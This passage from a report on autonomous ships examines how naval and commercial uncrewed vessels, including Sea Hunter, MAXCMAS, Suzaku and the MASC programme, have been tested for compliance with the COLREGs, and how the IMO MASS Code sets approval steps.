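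On another outing the boat steered itself through narrow channels, avoiding navigation marks and submerged hazards, and kept clear of ships it happened to meet. Leidos judged that the boat had satisfied the COLREGs in these "completely unscripted events". These encounters are the most realistic part of the evidence because no test team had arranged the traffic, but they are also the hardest to assess because Leidos did not report how many ships the boat met or what duties it had towards them. The company left for later tests encounters with several vessels and with vessels that behave as adversaries.

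### Sea Hunter's three tests

The full-size ship was the *Sea Hunter*, a 132-foot trimaran. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Leidos Completes Initial Performance Tests Of DARPA ACTUV USV* (2016) reports that it met or exceeded its targets for speed, manoeuvrability, stability and fuel use in trials off San Diego in mid-2016. These early trials required a pilot on board. They did not test compliance, but the software must account for how the ship turns and stops in order to act at the right time. The *Sea Hunter* is four times as long as the surrogate boat, so it would probably need to begin its turns earlier.

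DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's research sponsor, began testing the ship's sensors and autonomy in October 2016. Unmanned Systems Technology's *DARPA’s Autonomous Unmanned Surface Vessel Undergoes Testing* (2016) describes an early test in which the ship followed a route through several waypoints while nobody directed its course or speed. This is autonomous navigation, but a ship can follow waypoints without meeting another vessel, so the test does not by itself show compliance with the collision rules. Leidos also tested a control station from which a person ashore or on another ship could supervise the vessel and give it new tasks.

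*Sea Hunter* then passed three COLREGs tests of increasing difficulty between February and September 2017, in "operationally realistic scenarios", according to DARPA's *ACTUV “Sea Hunter” Prototype Transitions to Office of Naval Research* (2018). These tested the sensors and steering software together, so they covered more of the task than a simulation with perfect data.

DARPA's account omits the number of encounters, the number of other vessels, the pass mark and any failed attempts. "Passed" might mean that the ship complied every time, complied often enough, or succeeded after engineers had corrected a fault. The account also omits how often a supervisor intervened. If a supervisor takes control two minutes before the ship would have collided, the tracks show a safe passage, and only a log of interventions would show that the software failed. The tests were a real advance on those with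 the surrogate boat, but outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

In *Developing and Evaluating Safe Navigation of Autonomous Ships at Sea*, Touchton (2016), Leidos's chief autonomy scientist, wanted an autonomous ship to do more than avoid collisions within the rules. It should also manoeuvre as a ship with a human pilot would, and avoid surprising or alarming nearby crews. A tester could measure this by putting officers aboard the other vessel and asking what they expected at each stage of the encounter, but DARPA did not report doing so.

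Later work funded by the Office of Naval Research describes the design of a sea trial in more detail. Heistand and Payne, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, kept other traffic out of the software's picture of the test area, chose days with light winds and low seas, and started the vessels far enough apart for the software to have a steady track before the encounter began. They tested head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters in both roles, with a target that followed the rules in some runs and broke them in others. They also included borderline cases, such as a crossing that becomes a head-on meeting.

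These controls let testers compare one version of the software with the next, since small differences in the starting positions can change the outcome dramatically. They also remove weather, clutter and late detection, which cause much of the difficulty at sea. The scoring method does not cover safe speed, restricted visibility, lights or sound signals. Heistand and Payne's example scores come from a simulation with a basic decision tree and idealised sensors, so they do not show how any Navy vessel performed.

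### Overlord and the programmes that followed

The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office developed larger USVs in a separate programme called Ghost Fleet Overlord. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the programme spent about $370 million over three years, produced four vessels and ended with a demonstration in December 2021. The office then handed the vessels to the Navy.

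The uncrewed vessels *Nomad* and *Ranger* joined *Sea Hunter* and its sister *Seahawk* in the 2022 Rim of the Pacific exercise. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the Navy's programme office for uncrewed maritime systems had overall control, while sailors from a specialist uncrewed surface vessel division handled much of the day-to-day running. Seapower's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024) records that *Ranger* and *Mariner* crossed the Pacific during another exercise in 2023.

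Exercises bring a USV close to other ships, but the officers on the warships taking part know it is there and have probably been briefed about it, so they may give it more room than the officer of a passing bulk carrier would. The Congressional Research Service's account of Overlord contains no results on the COLREGs.

The Navy had planned to buy two classes, the Large and the Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel. In 2025 it merged them into one programme, the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC). The request for designs that July, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, contains a detailed autonomy requirement. A vessel should:

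- avoid hazards and other vessels by itself, including in low visibility and when it may not transmit radio signals
- continue its mission safely if it loses contact with its control station
- classify other vessels, and manoeuvre, in accordance with the COLREGs.

People would supervise the vessels from a station ashore or on another ship, and the Navy wanted one station to be able to control several vessels at once. A supervisor watching four vessels has less time to notice that one has misjudged a crossing, so a test with one supervisor per vessel would not represent how the Navy wanted to operate them.

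In its request, the Navy listed autonomous manoeuvring as a "highly desired" attribute but set no numerical requirements for it. The main design had to travel at least 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots or more, in moderate waves, with 25 tonnes of payload. Companies had to state how they had verified their claims, and could cite trials on the water, simulation or analysis. A company could therefore apply without having tested its vessel in an encounter with another ship at sea.

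The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires contracts for medium or large USVs to include a test in which the propulsion and electrical systems run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without maintenance or repair. The Navy cannot accept delivery until its Secretary certifies to Congress that the systems have passed. That section sets no equivalent requirement for collision avoidance. Machinery reliability is easier to define, but Congress could also have required a certificate stating the number and types of encounters a vessel had passed.

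The same act barred construction contracts for the first MASC vessels until the Secretary certified that their designers had left out systems to support people on board. The Navy had originally wanted room for eight people for up to two weeks. DARPA took a similar approach with *Defiant*, the ship from its No Manning Required Ship programme. The Navy planned to take over the ship in fiscal year 2026 to test equipment and tactics. The Congressional Research Service reports no test results for it.

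*Defiant* has no crew quarters, which makes the ship simpler but makes a long trial with a safety crew impractical. A supervisor has to follow in another vessel or rely on a data link, and if the link fails, nobody can take over. *Defiant* would therefore need stronger evidence before its first long voyage than *Sea Hunter* did with a pilot aboard.

### The 2026 marketplace

The Navy cancelled the MASC competition before buying any vessels. Gassler and Trinque explained that private investment and technology had advanced enough for the Navy to stop paying for prototypes and buy from companies that could already demonstrate a working vessel. In May 2026 the Navy selected seven companies for sea trials, to begin in June and finish by October. Each company that completed the trials would receive $15 million and become eligible for production orders (U.S. Navy, 2026).

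On 30 September, Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026) reported orders for ten vessels each from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies, at an average of $40 million per vessel. The trials had assessed whether the vessels could perceive their surroundings, navigate by the COLREGs and carry out a long mission. Leidos, PacMar and Sea Machines also completed the trials but received only the $15 million payment. The announcement did not mention Birdon, the seventh company.

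This is the clearest sign so far that compliance influences what the Navy buys. But the announcement did not include scores, the number of encounters or a pass mark. A production order also depends on price, payload and speed of delivery, so the choice of winners does not show which vessels followed the rules best.

The trials took less than four months, and passing could lead to an order worth about $400 million. An order that large gives a company good reason to tune its software to the encounters it expects in the tests, so the Navy would be wise to keep some encounters secret in the second phase of the marketplace, which it opened on 23 September.

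Military Times' *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out on MUSV* (2026) reported that Blue Water Autonomy and Saildrone sued after the Navy excluded them from the trials. In October the court ordered the Navy to reconsider Saildrone's exclusion but did not halt the other companies' trials, according to The Maritime Executive's *Saildrone Wins Court Challenge to USN’s New Procurement Evaluation Program* (2026).

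The vessels may change quickly after delivery. GAO recommends that the Navy develop robotic systems in short, repeated cycles, as leading companies do, and refine the requirements as it learns. That would let engineers fix a navigation fault within weeks instead of years. The Navy would also need to repeat a set of test encounters, in simulation and at sea, after every update to the steering software.

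### Smaller craft

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has reported on two smaller types. The Unmanned Influence Sweep System is a boat that tows mine-sweeping gear along pre-planned tracks and watches for obstacles with radar and cameras. DOT&E says fleet personnel ran it from a shore site in a 2019 assessment. In operational tests in fiscal year 2021, the boat set off the simulated mines but had problems that DOT&E said "challenged its operational effectiveness and suitability". That phrase could cover anything from the towed gear to the steering, so it doesn't show whether the boat complied with the COLREGs.

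The Marine Corps tried out five prototypes of its Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel in fiscal year 2023. DOT&E's *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)* reported that analysis was still under way and that performance could not yet be assessed. The Marine Corps ordered an end to the rapid-acquisition programme in September 2023, and DOT&E, the test office, stopped overseeing it in March 2024. DOT&E expects to resume oversight if the programme restarts in fiscal year 2027.

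The Navy has also run eight small USV prototypes with minimal human input, using a software package called Leviathan, as Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm* reports. Leviathan includes a library of autonomy software. If several types of craft used the same library, testers could apply some evidence from one type to another, but the craft would also share the library's faults. Testers would still need to check separately the distances at which each craft should act, because a small boat and a 190-foot ship turn differently.

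### Miles sailed and ships met

Saildrone's complaint against the Navy cited about 2.5 million nautical miles that its USVs had covered since 2012. That distance is strong evidence of endurance, but its value as evidence of compliance depends on how many ships the craft met at risk of collision and what the rules required of them each time. Many of Saildrone's craft travel by wind, and under Rule 18 a power-driven vessel must normally keep clear of a sailing vessel, so in many of their encounters the other ship would have had to give way. A motor vessel of the kind the Navy ordered would have to give way much more often, and Saildrone's total mileage shows little about how well software does that.

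A shorter distance can be just as hard to interpret. At 25 knots, a vessel would cover the Navy's 2,500 miles in 100 hours. At ten encounters a day, it would meet about 42 ships, fewer than half the number of scenarios the surrogate boat ran in 2014. It might meet none on an empty stretch of the Pacific. The 720-hour engine test can take place on land, so it need not involve any encounters.

In *Prototype Warfare* (2026), an opinion article in The Maritime Executive, Josh Richards thinks that a 2,500-mile voyage proves the engineering works, but that the Navy would learn more about how to use the vessels by operating them repeatedly with destroyers, supply ships and Marines. To test whether the vessels comply with the COLREGs, the Navy would also have to operate them repeatedly near ships whose crews had no part in the exercise.

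Long voyages could provide much better evidence if the Navy published a few more figures from them. For each type of encounter, it could report how many ships came within a stated distance, what duty the USV had under the rules, whether it complied, and how often a person intervened. Most of this data should already exist, because the vessels have to track other ships to avoid them. Without such figures, much of the public evidence on how these craft behave near unsuspecting crews comes from accidents, such as the Baltimore collision involving a craft under Navy contract.

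The need for these figures is growing as the vessels enter service. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reports that one of the Navy's drone boats was deploying for the first time by late October 2026.

### Stealth and accepted risk

Navies often want their warships to be hard to see and predict, while merchant ships benefit from the opposite. The COLREGs contain no exception for stealth or war. Rule 2 allows a vessel to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, but hiding from an enemy is a different purpose. When a vessel switches off its lights at night, other crews also lose the simplest way to tell which direction it is heading.

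The MASC requirement combined these aims, as vessels had to comply in low visibility and without radio transmissions. Radar transmits, so a silent vessel has to rely on cameras, thermal sensors, microphones and other ships' AIS broadcasts. Suppose that in fog it can't detect a small boat until the boat is one mile away. If the vessel is travelling at 25 knots and the boat is approaching at 15, they will meet 90 seconds later. Rule 6 would require the USV to slow down, perhaps a great deal, and it could then fall behind the warships it was meant to accompany. A test of radio silence on a clear day would miss this conflict, so the Navy would need to test fog and silence together and record the speed the software set.

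Navy leaders also value USVs because they can risk losing them. Gassler and Trinque told the Senate that a medium USV could be exposed to more risk than a crewed ship. That makes sense for enemy fire, but in a collision much of the danger falls on people in the other vessel, who have not agreed to it. A fishing boat's crew needs the same protection from a 190-foot ship whether or not the ship has a crew. The Navy could therefore accept more risk of losing a USV without allowing a higher failure rate in encounters with civilian traffic.

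Their testimony also lists harassment among the tasks for uncrewed systems, along with scouting, screening and attrition. Harassing another ship would presumably mean approaching it closely or getting in its way, but the COLREGs require a vessel to keep well clear. If commanders want software that can both harass ships and follow the rules, testers have to show that it never treats a merchant ship as a target for harassment.

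### Opponents who use the rules

An opponent can also exploit a vessel that always gives way. Suppose a USV is steering north at 10 knots with the coast to its west, and a small motorboat repeatedly approaches from starboard on a collision course. Each time, the USV properly turns 60 degrees to starboard, holds that course for 12 minutes and then steers north again. Each encounter moves it 1.7 miles east and sets it back a mile on its way north. After seven encounters it is 12 miles off its track, the full width of a territorial sea.

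An oracle that judged each encounter separately would pass the USV in all seven. The motorboat might also pass, since it held its course as the stand-on vessel each time. A court might find that the motorboat had broken Rule 2 by creating the encounters on purpose, but that ruling would come too late to help the USV. A human captain can recognise the pattern and challenge the boat by radio or call for help, whereas software that keeps no memory of earlier encounters will keep turning to give way.

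One response would be to have the USV sometimes refuse to give way. This unpredictability would deter opponents, but the USV would also refuse to give way to honest crews whenever its software mistook them for opponents. Slowing down keeps the vessel nearer its track but makes it easier to board. A safer approach is to keep obeying the rules, alert a supervisor when the same craft forces several manoeuvres, and plan a route with more room to starboard. If the vessel has lost its communications link, it needs an instruction it can follow alone, such as leaving the area.

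Testers could look for such weaknesses with the search methods that find rule violations in simulation. The search would control the other craft and look for lawful movements that push the USV furthest from its route, or closest to a shoal or a border. The Navy could then judge each version of the software by how far an opponent can displace the vessel, as well as by how well the software complies with the rules. Leidos recognised the need for adversarial tests in 2014, but neither its announcement nor DARPA's 2018 account reports any results from such tests.

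Other states have cited navigational safety as a reason for seizing American uncrewed craft. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article on the look-out rule, this is likely to continue while the legal status of these craft is disputed. China and Iran returned the craft they took, but Navy specialists found sensitive cameras missing from the one Iran had held. That suggests safety was not the only motive, so clearer rules might not stop seizures. Published evidence of compliance would at least make the safety argument harder to defend. It might also ease the concern, raised by the Congressional Research Service, that large USVs could cause miscalculation or escalation at sea.

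The Navy has a reasonable case for keeping some test results secret. An opponent who knew the distance at which a USV starts to give way, or the angle at which it misclassifies a target, could use this to steer it. But an opponent would learn much less from pass rates for each type of encounter than from the thresholds in the software. The Navy could publish the rates and give the thresholds to DOT&E or GAO, which already handles classified material on these programmes.

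Those thresholds may also change between peace and war. In Heistand and Payne's scheme, the operator sets the minimum CPA that the vessel tries to keep. A commander could reduce it from two miles to half a mile so that the vessel stays with a convoy, and the software would then give way later and pass closer. Trials at two miles would not show that the vessel is safe at half a mile, so the Navy would have to test every setting that commanders may use. It might also add a wartime mode that departs from the rules. It would then have to show that a software fault or a lost link cannot put the vessel into that mode, and that the vessel returns to the ordinary rules when civilian ships are nearby.

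## How have commercial autonomous ships been tested?

Commercial developers usually test in stages, starting with desktop simulation and moving on to bridge simulators, real equipment in a simulated sea, trials on a small boat, and finally voyages in real traffic on a full-size ship with a crew ready to take over. They have described the early stages in some detail, but for voyages on full-size ships they, like the US Navy, tend to report distances and hours rather than the results of each encounter.

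### What each kind of test can reveal

Garofano, Pang and Negenborn (2025) describe most of these steps at Delft University of Technology in *Toward a structured framework for control performance and safety assessment*. Their laboratory starts with simulation, then connects real sensors and actuators to the simulated environment (hardware in the loop). It tests scale models in a towing tank before moving to open water. Other projects add networked bridge simulators, which are full-size mock-ups of ships' bridges that share one simulated sea, so that people can steer the other ships.

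| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop simulation | Bad decisions, across thousands of encounters | How other crews react, and faults in real equipment |
| Networked bridge simulators | How mariners judge a manoeuvre and respond to it | Rare failures and real sensor errors |
| Hardware in the loop | Delays, lost messages and commands the equipment cannot carry out | Errors in the simulated sea or traffic |
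| Small boat | The effects of waves, real motion and real sensors | How a large ship turns and stops |
| Full-size ship with a crew | Whether everything works together in real traffic | What the software would have done if the crew had not stepped in |

Bridge simulators miss rare failures because they run in real time. The crossing used throughout this report takes 18 minutes, so the 300 runs without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 1 per cent would take 90 hours, not counting setup.

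Small boats are quicker to test, but the other vessel in the encounter is often unrealistic. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters between two autonomous vessels, with no collisions or rule violations. In one head-on encounter, each vessel planned to make half of the avoiding manoeuvre and correctly predicted that the other would do the same. But both vessels ran the same planner, and a human helmsman might have made the whole manoeuvre or none of it. Ten clean runs of each type are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

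### MAXCMAS

The British project MAXCMAS (Machine Executable Collision Regulations for Marine Autonomous Systems) ran from 2015 to the end of 2017 and used most of these steps. Rolls-Royce led it, working with the classification society Lloyd's Register, the defence company Atlas Elektronik UK, Queen's University Belfast and Warsash Maritime Academy, Southampton Solent University's college for ships' officers. The partners turned the COLREGs and good seamanship into more than a hundred requirements.

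*Autonomous COLREGs Compliant Ship Navigation, Using Bridge Simulators and an Unmanned Vessel* (Mediavilla Varas, Caharija and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan to test navigation software on six networked bridge simulators at Warsash. One simulator would run the software, and qualified officers would operate up to five others. The scenarios had five levels: open water with one or two targets, the approach to a coast, heavy traffic in confined water, situations that call for good seamanship, and emergencies with failing sensors.

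The first 36 trials were simpler. Each involved one target ship, which an instructor steered from the simulator's control room (Mediavilla Varas, Hirdaris and colleagues, 2017, *MAXCMAS Project*). The trials covered head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters. The target followed the rules in some trials and took a wrong course or speed in others. The software received accurate positions at first and degraded ones later.

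Assessors checked whether the software detected the target in range, recognised the risk, chose the right rule, acted early and substantially, kept a safe distance and returned to its planned track. They also used a weighted score based on the closest point of approach (CPA), the time to CPA and the ship's track. The software responded correctly to targets that followed the rules. After the developers changed it to recognise targets that did not, it also met the criteria in trials with those targets.

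A failure rate is hard to estimate from these trials. Mediavilla Varas and colleagues do not say how many went badly before the software was changed, and runs of the old version are not evidence for the new one. Even 36 clean runs of a single version would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 8 per cent.

The pass rule was also lenient, because the system failed only if it missed the same criterion again in later experiments. This makes sense during development, but the MAXCMAS planner was partly random. It repeatedly adjusted a group of possible manoeuvres towards the best found so far, with some random variation, so the same encounter could produce different paths. If it handled one scenario badly one time in five, it would fail both the first run and a single retest only 4 per cent of the time, and the assessors would need 14 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault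 at least once.

The partners considered adding a "policing function", a simpler program that limits what the planner may do. Engineers could check such a program under existing software standards because it always gives the same output for the same input. Krasowski and Althoff later did something similar by restricting a learned planner to moves that another program had verified.

### How the settings changed the test

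In *A Multiobjective Optimization Approach for COLREGs-compliant Path Planning of Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, Hu, Naeem and colleagues describe some of the harder bridge-simulator encounters. In a crossing in open water, own ship gave way by turning. In confined water, a turn alone could not remove the risk, so own ship also halved its speed. In a channel in San Francisco Bay, at most about a mile wide, own ship was overtaking to starboard when the other ship, which should have held its course, also turned to starboard. Own ship then planned a second avoiding manoeuvre, relying on Rule 2.

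The software detected a risk of collision only when both CPA and TCPA fell below limits that the researchers set for each scenario. The table shows three of these settings applied to the usual crossing, in which both ships travel at 10 knots.

| CPA and TCPA limits | Where the researchers used them | Distance at which own ship would act in the crossing | Smallest turn that restores the CPA limit |
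|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles, 12 minutes | Head-on, bridge simulator | 2.83 miles | 90° |
| 1 mile, 12 minutes | Head-on, desktop simulation | 2.83 miles | 41° |
| 0.2 miles, 6 minutes | San Francisco Bay, bridge simulator | 1.41 miles | 16° |

A limit of 0.2 miles may be reasonable in a narrow channel, but in open water it could produce a late turn that the other crew might not notice. The software has a minimum turn, which could prevent this if set high enough. As with the Navy's vessels, each setting needs its own tests.

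If the planner found no safe path within its time limit, typically two seconds, it was designed to stop the ship unless stopping would cause a collision. Hu and colleagues never encountered this situation in the simulator or on the water, where the software usually had fewer than ten vessels to consider. The trials therefore did not test this fallback, which the ship would be most likely to need in heavy traffic.

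The project's desktop tests simulated many encounters but changed only one variable at a time, such as the target's speed or the range at which own ship detected it, so they could miss a failure that occurs only when a fast target is also detected late. The partners also planned to replay historical collisions with the MAXCMAS software steering every ship. If a replay ends without a collision, that may be because the software has replaced the crew whose mistake own ship would have had to deal with.

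### From the simulator to an 11-metre boat

The plan for the sea trials separated the causes of failure better. An 11-metre uncrewed boat called ARCIMS would first avoid simulated targets on open water. This stage tests whether the real boat moves as the simulator predicted. The boat would next meet a real boat that transmitted its exact position, and finally it would have to find the target with its own sensors. If it passed the second stage and failed the third, engineers would know to check the sensors first.

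Rolls-Royce's *MAXCMAS success suggests COLREGs remain relevant for autonomous ships* (2018) announced that the boat had avoided collisions under real conditions, even when a give-way vessel failed to act. The announcement does not give the number of encounters, failures or takeovers, so the only evidence for this result is the partners' own statement.

Rolls-Royce also called the software's collision avoidance "indistinguishable from good seafarer behaviour", because Warsash instructors had assessed it as they would assess a person. Using the same standard for both is a sensible start, but to show that nobody can tell the two apart, the instructors would have to grade a mixture of human and software runs without knowing which was which. Rolls-Royce does not describe such a test. Warsash was not an independent judge either. Southampton Solent University's *Project MAXCMAS* lists Warsash staff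 among those who defined the test scenarios.

### Do expert judges agree?

A later Solent study, *MASS, COLREG, and technologies* (2024), combined bridge-simulator data with assessments by lecturers in maritime simulation. The algorithm was difficult to validate mainly because the rules are subjective and seafarers avoid collisions in different ways. According to the study, the open-ended terms in Rule 2, "ordinary practice of seamen" and "special circumstances", are a huge challenge for programmers.

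If good seafarers solve the same encounter differently, good lecturers may also grade the same solution differently. The percentage of runs on which they agree can hide this. If two lecturers each pass 90 per cent of manoeuvres for unrelated reasons, they will agree on 82 per cent by chance (both pass 81 per cent and both fail 1 per cent). An agreement rate of 85 per cent would then be barely better than chance. A study needs to report agreement beyond chance, ideally on a set of runs that includes plenty of doubtful manoeuvres.

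The Solent study found benefits in repeated rounds of testing and development with experienced seafarers. This is probably the best way to find faults that a formula misses. However, if developers adjust software until a few lecturers are satisfied, it may become tuned to those lecturers' preferences, so a final test should use new assessors as well as new encounters.

### The *Suzaku*'s 107 manoeuvres

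Between 26 February and 1 March 2022, the 749-gross-ton container ship *Suzaku* travelled about 790 kilometres between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay in Japan. According to NYK (2022), a shipping group whose companies took part, a consortium of 30 Japanese companies ran the voyage to simulate the actual operation of a fully autonomous ship. The voyage was part of MEGURI2040, a national programme funded mainly by a charity, The Nippon Foundation. The foundation's *5th Demonstration Test of Fully Autonomous Ship Navigation Successfully Completed* (2022) reports that a centre on shore could monitor the ship and operate it in an emergency.

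Riviera, a maritime news publisher, reports that the journey took 40 hours, that the ship operated fully autonomously for 99 per cent of it, and that it made 107 collision-avoidance manoeuvres on the outbound leg alone. MarineLink reports that the consortium's programme director suggested the system avoided 400 to 500 ships in total.

These figures show that the software could work for many hours in busy water, which no simulator can establish, but they don't show how well it followed the rules. If the outbound leg took half of the 40 hours, the ship manoeuvred about once every 11 minutes. The 107 manoeuvres could have been clear, early turns for 107 different ships, or several small turns for each of a few dozen ships, which vessels should avoid under Rule 8. The count also omits every occasion on which the ship should have turned and didn't, and the encounters in which its duty was to hold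 its course.

The 99 per cent figure is just as hard to interpret. The remaining 1 per cent is 24 minutes, in which the crew could have steered by hand in harbour or taken over 24 times, for a minute each time, to prevent a collision.

The ship's look-out system used 18 cameras. Its developer, Orca AI, had trained it on a year of data collected aboard the *Suzaku* to recognise targets against the complicated Japanese shoreline. This training suited the voyage, but the results may not carry over to another coast or another ship's cameras.

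Another MEGURI2040 consortium, led by the shipping company MOL, used a coastal container ship and a car ferry to compare the two types of ship. PortNews reports that the group ran a safety test in a 3D simulator in October 2021, before the sea trial. Testing related technology on different ships can expose assumptions that hold for only one type of ship. Such tests would be more useful if developers published how both ships handled the same encounters.

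### A ferry that carries passengers

The programme's second stage, which began in 2023, involves four ships. The *Olympia Dream Seto*, a 500-passenger ferry between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima, is the furthest along. NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026) describes the ferry's route through the Seto Inland Sea as having heavy traffic and many islands and reefs. Safety evaluations there checked whether the sensors worked properly and whether the planner correctly generated routes to avoid collisions.

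The ferry passed government inspections in July and December 2025. After the July inspection, a person had to be involved in every task of the navigation system. After the December inspection, the ferry could operate as an autonomous ship with only its ordinary crew aboard and no developers. Government inspectors are more independent than a consortium or its funder, but NYK's account does not give the number of encounters, avoiding manoeuvres or interventions they based their decision on.

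Satoru Kuwahara, who directs the consortium, says the system is not meant to run without human help all year. People can step in when traffic is heavy and the collision risk is much higher, or when the system becomes less stable. This is a cautious way to run a ferry, but it makes the software's record look better because people handle some of the hardest encounters.

Suppose a ship has 100 encounters, 20 of them hard. The crew takes over in 10 of the hard ones, and the software complies in the other 90 encounters. The operator could truthfully report that the software complied in every encounter it handled. But if the software would have broken a rule in each of the 10 encounters the crew took over, its compliance rate without the crew's help would have been 90 per cent overall and 50 per cent in hard encounters.

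Kuwahara also describes a concept in which the bridge is empty but people remain elsewhere on the ship. Someone would have to reach the bridge and understand the situation before taking over. A trial with an officer already at the controls does not measure this delay. The programme plans for shore centres to monitor and support several ships at once, so its tests should include two ships that need help at the same moment.

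### Chinese trials

The *Zhi Fei* is a 117-metre Chinese container ship with a top speed of 12 knots. Splash247, a shipping news site, reported that it entered service between Qingdao and Dongjiakou, in Shandong province, after months of trials. A Chinese report published by the International Hydrographic Organization lists three modes for the ship: crewed, remotely controlled, and autonomous without a crew.

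The Zhi Fei entered commercial service in April 2022 but did not dock autonomously until February 2026, according to Chinese officials cited in The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Ship Completes First Autonomous Docking and Cargo Handling* (2026). Container News' *China’s Zhi Fei achieves world-first fully unmanned container operation in Qingdao* says that the earlier phases still relied on human intervention for the most complex manoeuvres in port. Years of service as an "autonomous" ship can therefore include a good deal of human steering. Records of the time spent and the encounters in each mode would show how much humans steered and what the software did by itself.

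Docking is also a different skill from collision avoidance, so the 2026 docking adds little to the evidence on the COLREGs.

In December 2025 the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society, certified another Chinese autonomous navigation system after tests aboard an oceangoing bulk carrier. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China's autonomous navigation system certified by American Bureau of Shipping* (2025) reports that the tests validated how the system perceived its surroundings, decided how to avoid collisions and navigated under human supervision. An outside body ran these tests, which is an advantage over the *Suzaku* trial. But the reported result, roughly that the system meets leading international standards, does not show how often the system complied with the collision regulations or how often the supervisor had to act.

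### Why the results cannot yet be compared

The results of the full-size trials mostly cover whether the ship completed its voyage or task and how much of it the software handled. These results help owners judge whether the technology works.

| Trial | Setting | Main reported result | Who reported or judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Suzaku*, 2022 | Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay, busy traffic | 107 avoiding manoeuvres outbound, autonomy active 99% of the time | Consortium and funder |
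| *Olympia Dream Seto*, 2025 | Ferry route in the Seto Inland Sea | Passed two inspections | Government inspectors |
| *Zhi Fei*, 2022–2026 | Qingdao to Dongjiakou, coastal | Commercial service, then autonomous docking | Chinese officials |
| Bulk carrier, 2025 | Oceangoing ship | Certificate | ABS |

None of these accounts includes the number of interventions, and even that number would mean little without a common definition. A captain who takes over whenever another ship comes within two miles will intervene far more often than one who waits until half a mile, even if both ships run the same software. A single count can also mix takeovers that prevented a collision, takeovers that interrupted a manoeuvre that would have gone well, and planned switches to manual control for entering a harbour. An operator who wants a low count also has a reason to discourage crews from stepping in, which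 would make the trial more dangerous. Regulators should therefore ask for the time, place and reason for each intervention rather than set a target number.

Testers could then find out what the software would have done by loading the recorded traffic and sensor data into a simulator, removing the crew's takeover and letting the software continue. The other ships' recorded tracks would be less reliable after the takeover, because their crews were reacting to what the human operators did, so testers would have to simulate several plausible responses. If the software avoided a collision and complied with the regulations in all of them, the takeover was probably unnecessary. If it failed in most of them, the encounter should count against the software even though the voyage ended safely.

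## What must be shown before an autonomous vessel may sail?

Since 1 July 2026, governments have had an international procedure, the MASS Code, for deciding whether an autonomous cargo ship may sail under their flag. IMO adopted the Code that May. An applicant must plan tests of the ship's collision avoidance, run them and show that the ship passed. For each ship, the applicant and the flag administration agree which encounters to run and what counts as passing.

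### From the scoping exercise to the Code

IMO started by reviewing how its own treaties could cover autonomous ships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) dates this to 2018, when the committees for safety, legal affairs and port formalities each began a scoping exercise on their treaties. The review ended in 2021 and favoured keeping as much of the present text of the COLREGs as possible. The Code is consistent with that, since it leaves the rules unchanged and sets out how an owner can show that a ship follows them.

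According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the Code took nearly a decade of negotiation, legal work and trials at sea. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted it at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. The Code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should", but the drafters worded it so that governments could later make it mandatory.

The Code covers cargo ships that come under the first chapter of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship construction and equipment. In practice, these are ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's volume. A flag administration applies the Code only where it considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The Code excludes high-speed cargo craft, government ships on non-commercial service, and passenger ships, so the ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* would not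 qualify.

### Five steps to a certificate

The Code divides approval into five steps, which may overlap. It does not single out collision avoidance, so the last column of the table shows how each step applies to it.

| Step | What the applicant submits | What the administration can settle about collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | Concept of operations, outline risk assessment, first list of requirements | Where the ship will sail, and who or what decides to turn |
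| 2. Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, division of tasks between people and software, list of departures from existing regulations, verification and validation plan | Which encounters to test, and what counts as a pass |
| 3. Testing | A procedure before each test and a report afterwards | Whether the results meet the plan |
| 4. Final approval | Final design, summary of the evidence, statement that the ship meets the requirements | Restrictions on the ship, and later inspections |
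| 5. Operation | Revised documents after a change | Whether the change calls for new tests |

Every step depends on the concept of operations, a document that describes the ship, its purpose and its limits. For each phase of a voyage, it states which functions software performs, who supervises them and from where. In the earlier crossing, it would show whether the software, an officer on the bridge or an operator ashore was responsible for ordering the turn to 060.

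The verification and validation plan sets out how the applicant will prove that these functions work. The Code lists eight matters for the plan to cover, including the riskiest functions, incorrect or unexpected inputs, the system's reaction to faults, and its fail-safe modes. A wrong bearing from the tracker is an incorrect input, so a good plan would include the kind of sensor error that can hide a collision. But the list does not mention types of encounter, numbers of runs or the behaviour of target ships, so a plan with only one head-on meeting and one crossing could address all eight matters.

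The administration approves the plan before testing starts, which should stop an applicant from picking a flattering measure afterwards. However, the Code allows both the plan and the list of requirements to change in response to the results. Engineers need some of this freedom, since a trial may reveal a hazard nobody had thought of. The same freedom would also let an applicant whose ship passed 0.35 miles from another ask to lower the minimum from half a mile to a third. An administration could guard against this by keeping the original criterion on file and reporting the result against both the original and the revised criteria.

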